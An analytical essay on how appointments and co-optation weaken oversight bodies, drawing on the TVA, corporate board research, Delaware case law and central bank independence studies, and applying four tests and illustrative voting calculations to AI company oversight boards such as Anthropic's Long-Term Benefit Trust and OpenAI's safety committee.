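Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions in the United States. Many local leaders distrusted it as outside interference from Washington. The agency responded by promising to work through the valley's own people and institutions, under a doctrine of "grass-roots" democracy. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick examined who gained power as a result. He defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

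*Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) describes the two forms of co-optation that Selznick distinguished. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs the public to accept its authority, and informal co-optation when it must adjust to pressure from people who already hold power.

The TVA used both formal co-optation, which shares the appearance and burdens of power, and informal co-optation, which shares power itself. It formally co-opted the farmers' associations in each county by having them help run its fertiliser trials, which gave their members duties and public responsibility but very little say over policy. It informally co-opted the state agricultural colleges by handing them most of its farm programme. The colleges' local agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for mainly better-off farmers. The colleges and their allies defended the TVA politically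 and in return gained influence well beyond fertiliser. By Selznick's account, they got the agency to oppose rival federal farm programmes and to buy less land for public ownership around its reservoirs.

The people with the most visible roles at the TVA had the least influence, so anyone who judged it by its committees would have misread it. Similarly, during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its job offers did more to bring Sam Altman back than any director's vote. An outsider therefore has to look for members who have no real power, and for suppliers, investors or staff who have power without a seat on the board.

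Selznick thought the TVA's leaders mostly believed in their doctrine, which also happened to protect the agency. An AI company's executives may likewise be sincere when they invite respected outsiders onto a council, so their sincerity is little help in judging whether the council has any power.

### What friendly appointments do to a board

Company directors are the best-studied overseers, and thousands of them owe their seats partly to the chief executive they supervise. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) examined American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010 and counted directors as co-opted if they had joined after the chief executive took office. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted.

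Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by about two-thirds when the share of co-opted directors rose by one standard deviation, or roughly three seats on a board of ten. The link almost vanished on fully co-opted boards. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay did not depend more on results.

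The usual measure of independence explained very little of the variation in how closely directors monitored the chief executive. Independent directors who had joined during his tenure monitored him weakly. Those who had arrived before him, and had often helped to hire him, were associated with closer monitoring.

Coles and colleagues got similar results after removing the effect of the chief executive's time in office. This helps address the objection that co-option is a sign of success, since good chief executives keep their jobs longer and so fill more seats. They also used a change in stock exchange rules after 2002 that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors, all of whom joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen independence increased co-option. The results mostly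 held for those companies too.

The study's method of identifying dismissals is a weak point. Companies rarely admit to sacking a chief executive, so the study counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Only about 2.5% of chief executives left this way in a given year, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt rules for recovering executives' pay, especially where a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted boards to takeover defences and notes that co-opted directors have become more common since 2002.

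Friendship with the chief executive can affect a director's independence even when the chief executive had no part in the appointment. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) collected biographical details on the directors and chief executives of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005. They treated a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two characteristics, such as military service, university, region of birth, academic subject or industry. A mutual connection through another director could also count. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when socially tied directors were not counted as independent.

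Boards that passed the stricter test paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million, and were quicker to dismiss one who performed badly. The test is a crude measure of social ties, since two business graduates from the Northeast may never have met, but such random errors would normally make a real effect harder to detect.

Civil society members can also have financial ties to a company through the organizations they work for. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay when their companies gave money to charities connected with members of the pay committee. An AI company that appoints the head of a nonprofit to its oversight board and also funds the nonprofit creates the same problem, even if it pays the member nothing. Disclosure rules for overseers should therefore cover grants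 to their employers.

Coles and colleagues' measure needs adjusting for companies still run by their founders. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so every director who joined later would count as co-opted, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. Helen Toner would also count as co-opted, because she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, yet she voted to dismiss him. For these companies, it makes more sense to count the seats that management can neither fill nor block. Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, but filling one of those four seats requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, so only three seats would count.

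### How Delaware courts treat friendship

Delaware judges have to decide whether friendship or gratitude makes a director unfit to judge a colleague. The issue often arises when shareholders want to sue executives on the company's behalf. The board ordinarily controls such a lawsuit, but it loses that control if too many directors are close to the people accused.

In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Larry Ellison, then Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors of selling shares when they knew bad results were coming. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended ending the case. Neither professor depended on Oracle for a living. But one of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the investigators, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given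 it money and discussed giving much more.

The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the lawsuit because the committee had not proved its independence. He reasoned that friendship and collegiality can influence people, as money can. He did not find that the professors had been dishonest, and the next year he ruled in favour of the accused directors on the merits. The committee may well have been right, but its ties to the defendants gave shareholders no good reason to trust its conclusion.

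Ordinary friendship is often not enough to show that a director lacks independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who moved in the same social circles as Martha Stewart could still consider a claim against her. The outcome differed from the Oracle case partly because of the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to establish its own independence, while the plaintiff in *Beam* had to raise a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence.

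The same court took personal loyalty more seriously in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which a shareholder wanted to sue the leaders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. The outcome depended partly on whether a director named W. J. Rankin was independent of the chief executive. A lower court had treated him as independent because he once voted against the chief executive on whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The Supreme Court disagreed. Rankin owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him, and his vote on separating the two roles was poor evidence that he would agree to sue the chief executive.

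The point about Rankin's vote also applies to AI oversight boards. A member who has opposed management over the wording of a policy may still be unwilling to halt the company's most important product.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge directors' independence in court cases over deals in which insiders have an interest. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, and the director is not a party to the deal, judges must presume that the director is disinterested. Shareholders can overcome the presumption only with substantial and specific facts about a material interest or relationship. Nomination by someone with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence of bias.

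This is compatible with the research on co-opted boards, though it may not seem so, because courts and outsiders are asking different questions. Coles and colleagues describe an average across many boards. That average can't establish that any one director is biased, so a judge should hesitate to undo a deal because of it. Someone deciding how far to trust an oversight board doesn't have to presume anything. The 2025 change also concerns directors of listed companies. It can now apply to Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't cover the trustees who elect four of them or the members of Meta's Oversight Board.

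### Seven votes under one charter

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much appointments matter when the rules stay the same. Suppose an oversight board has seven members, and four votes block a release. Well-informed people disagree about the release. An impartial member has a 50% chance of voting to block it, while a member sympathetic to management has a 20% chance. All seven vote independently of each other.

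| Sympathetic members | Chance that the board blocks the release |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 | 3% |

No member of this board takes orders, and even the most sympathetic would block one contested release in five, but a board of seven such members would block only about one in 30. The charter is the same in every row, so a lawyer reading it would find the board's powers equally strong in each case.

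Appointing members sympathetic to management weakens a board's oversight mostly before those members reach a majority. With three of them on a board of seven, the chance that the board blocks management has already fallen by more than half, so critics who wait for the fourth appointment to object will be late.

The assumption that members vote independently is generous, because people on a small board talk to each other and often defer to whoever knows most. If the four sympathetic members always voted together, and still had a 20% chance of voting to block, the board would block 20% of contested releases, slightly more than the 15% in the table. But the other three members' votes would no longer affect the outcome, because the four would always form a majority.

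### What central bank research measures

Economists found a gap between rules and practice when they tried to measure the independence of central banks. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), scored the laws of 72 countries on 16 features, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, and limits on lending to the government. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, because governments there often ignored the law.

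Cukierman and his colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Argentina replaced its governor almost every year on average, whatever the law allowed. Among developing countries, those that changed governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Cukierman and his colleagues suggested that independence is probably low when governors typically last less than four or five years, because each new government can then install its own. They also sent specialists a questionnaire about what happened in practice.

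The timing of a central bank governor's departure can suggest the reason for it. In a later study, Cukierman and Webb counted how often a governor lost office within six months of a change of government. Turkey's president dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last of them two days after a sharp rise in interest rates, probably because of it.

Low turnover doesn't always show independence, as these researchers recognised, because a central bank governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. High turnover doesn't always show a lack of it. Five of the nine people known to have served as Anthropic trustees had left by November 2026. With five seats over just more than three years, that is about 0.3 departures per seat per year, or an average stay of roughly three years, which would suggest weak independence at a central bank. But Anthropic can't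 dismiss trustees, so the figure is better evidence of lost experience than of pressure from the company. At Axon, nine members left in one day because they were willing to oppose management.

A record of departures from an AI oversight board is useful only if it includes dates and reasons. A company could publish when each member joined and left, who made each decision, and which disputes were open at the time. An anonymous questionnaire would also work well, since former members could say whether they received the documents they asked for and whether anyone hinted at consequences for a vote.

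Central bank researchers could compare dozens of countries over four decades, and they could check each bank's independence against its country's inflation. Only a handful of AI oversight boards exist, most are a few years old, and there is no agreed, regularly published measure of how recklessly a company behaves. Turnover at these boards can therefore raise suspicion but can't yet support a statistical conclusion.

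### Four tests an outsider can apply

The research on directors and central banks suggests looking at four things.

- **Nomination.** Who proposes and chooses the members? Yoshino and Lemos argue that an oversight body must control its own membership.
- **Reversal.** Can the company remove a member, or take back the power, without anyone else's consent?
- **Critics.** Could a qualified person who has publicly criticised the company get a seat, and who would have to agree?
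- **Costly decisions.** Has the body ever made management do something expensive that it did not want to do? Stokel-Walker points out that a legal right to intervene is different from actually intervening.

The first two questions depend on documents and the last on the record. The question about critics needs both, because the rules may allow critics to be appointed even if none ever are.

| Body | Who nominates | Can the company reverse it alone? | Could a known critic get a seat? | Costly decision against management? |
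| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Yes, and it created a narrower council in 2022 | Yes, if Axon agreed; a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation served | No binding power; Axon followed its advice on facial recognition and halted the drones after the resignations |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, with formal appointment by the trustees; Facebook helped to pick the first members | No, but it can stop paying after its current commitment | Yes, without Meta's consent | More than 200 rulings, nearly all cheap to obey |
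| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company | Members yes, through the Foundation's board; changes to its authority require notice to California | Yes, if that board agreed; Paul Christiano serves | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees; Anthropic's board chose the first five | Trustees no; the founders could change the trust with others' support, on terms not fully public | Yes, if a majority of trustees agreed | None known |

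Axon's board has the weakest formal rules but by far the best evidence that its members would stand up to management. The rules did not protect members who criticized management, and those members lost their seats when they used their only sanction, resignation. Their willingness to oppose management worked once, even without formal power.

Meta's board does best on reversal and critics, but only within a narrow area. Its record on costly decisions is weaker than the number of rulings suggests, because none has threatened a major source of Meta's income.

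OpenAI's weak point is nomination. Christiano is a real critic, and his appointment counts in the company's favour, but it is weaker evidence of a transfer of authority than it would be if management could not have blocked it. The directors who appointed him could have refused, and most of them also help to run the business he oversees.

One critic also changes the chance of a block less than the publicity around the appointment may suggest. Replacing one of the seven sympathetic members on the illustrative board with a critic who blocks contested releases nine times out of ten raises that chance from 3% to about 9%. The calculation leaves out a critic's ability to persuade colleagues, demand documents and dissent in public, which may well be worth more than the vote. A company that seats a critic in good faith should therefore protect those abilities in writing.

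Anthropic's trust does well on nomination because its trustees could appoint even a fierce critic of the company without management's approval, although they would have to consult management first. The trust has no visible record of conflict with the company. It is unclear how easily its authority could be reversed, because the trust agreement is still private.

A company could also pass all four tests for a power that matters little. Outsiders should therefore apply the tests separately to each important power, such as control over releases, internal use of models, or the choice of directors. Meta, for example, has given its board the power to decide on posts but only an advisory role on policy, and a single verdict on the board's independence would hide that difference.

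### Why a run of approvals proves little

If an oversight board approves ten releases in a row, that is weak evidence that the company's products are safe, as the company may claim, or that the board is a rubber stamp, as critics may claim. Most releases are probably uncontroversial, and any competent board would approve them.

Ten routine approvals in a row are only weak evidence that a board is sympathetic to management. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider initially thinks a board is equally likely to be impartial or sympathetic. An impartial board approves 95% of routine releases, and a sympathetic one approves them all. The impartial board would then approve ten in a row about 60% of the time, so after seeing ten approvals, the outsider should raise the chance that the board is sympathetic from 50% to only about 63%.

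Suppose the same outsider had instead seen the board block one contested release. In the voting example, seven impartial members block such a release half the time, and seven sympathetic members about 3% of the time. Seeing the block would lower the outsider's estimate of the chance that the board is sympathetic from 50% to about 6%. One refusal against the company's interests is therefore far more informative than a long list of approvals.

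Refusals can also mislead, because management might let an overseer block a product it already wanted to drop and then take credit for obeying. OpenAI had commercial and political reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so even if the committee had formally ordered the delay, the order would have been only moderate evidence of independence. The most convincing evidence would be a refusal that management had argued against in writing and that cost the company money it could not recover by waiting a few weeks.

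A board's veto can also influence managers who expect it, even if the board never uses it. Outsiders could distinguish this influence from submission to management if the board published the changes it had requested before each vote. If a model's weak safeguards became strong during the board's review, that is evidence of oversight even though the board approved the model.

Vote counts would also help. If the seven sympathetic members of the illustrative board judged separately, they would unanimously approve a contested release only about 21% of the time, and would do so five times in a row less than once in 2,000 times. A record like that would suggest that they were not judging separately. They might be settling their differences before they vote, as many boards prefer to do, so the company should publish the objections members raised along the way as well as the final count.

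### When shared values are not capture

Every company will want overseers who care about its mission, and that isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. The people who know most about dangerous AI models have often worked at the same few laboratories, studied together and come to similar conclusions. A strict version of Hwang and Kim's test would disqualify many of them and leave a board of people from outside the field, who might be independent but would need management to explain every result.

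Executives may also tell a friendly board more. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled a chief executive who decides how much to tell the directors. Telling them more gets him better advice but makes it easier for them to interfere. If the directors are too tough, he withholds information and they supervise him badly. The model suggests that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. The argument is much weaker if overseers have other sources of information, such as embedded evaluators or an internal auditor who reports to them.

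Some evidence on co-opted directors is positive. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, and attributed it partly to managers worrying less about losing their jobs if a risky project failed. Shareholders may welcome this, but it is less reassuring in an AI company, where the public wants overseers partly because managers may take risks that could harm other people.

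Overseers can share a company's values without depending on its management. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had joined a nonprofit whose mission they supported, and they could support that mission while removing the person who ran the organization. Axon's advisers had worked with the company for years and had accepted several defeats before they resigned. In both cases, the overseers agreed with the organization's purpose and could judge management by it.

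Agreement about strategy is more dangerous than agreement about purpose. A trustee with no personal loyalty to anyone, but who fully accepts the Anthropic founders' view that safety depends on staying ahead commercially, may conclude that almost any delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. In the voting example, such a trustee would have a 20% chance of voting to block a contested release, and a board of seven such trustees would still block only 3% of contested releases. The effect on the people exposed to those releases would be the same as if the members had been captured.

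A member who supports the company out of conviction should become more willing to block a release as test results get worse, while one who supports it out of loyalty will find reasons to go along. Outsiders can see this difference only if they know what the member thought beforehand. Christiano published his estimates of the risk when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, so readers can compare them with what he later supports. An oversight board could go further and ask every nominee to state publicly, before taking a seat, which test results would lead them to vote against a release.
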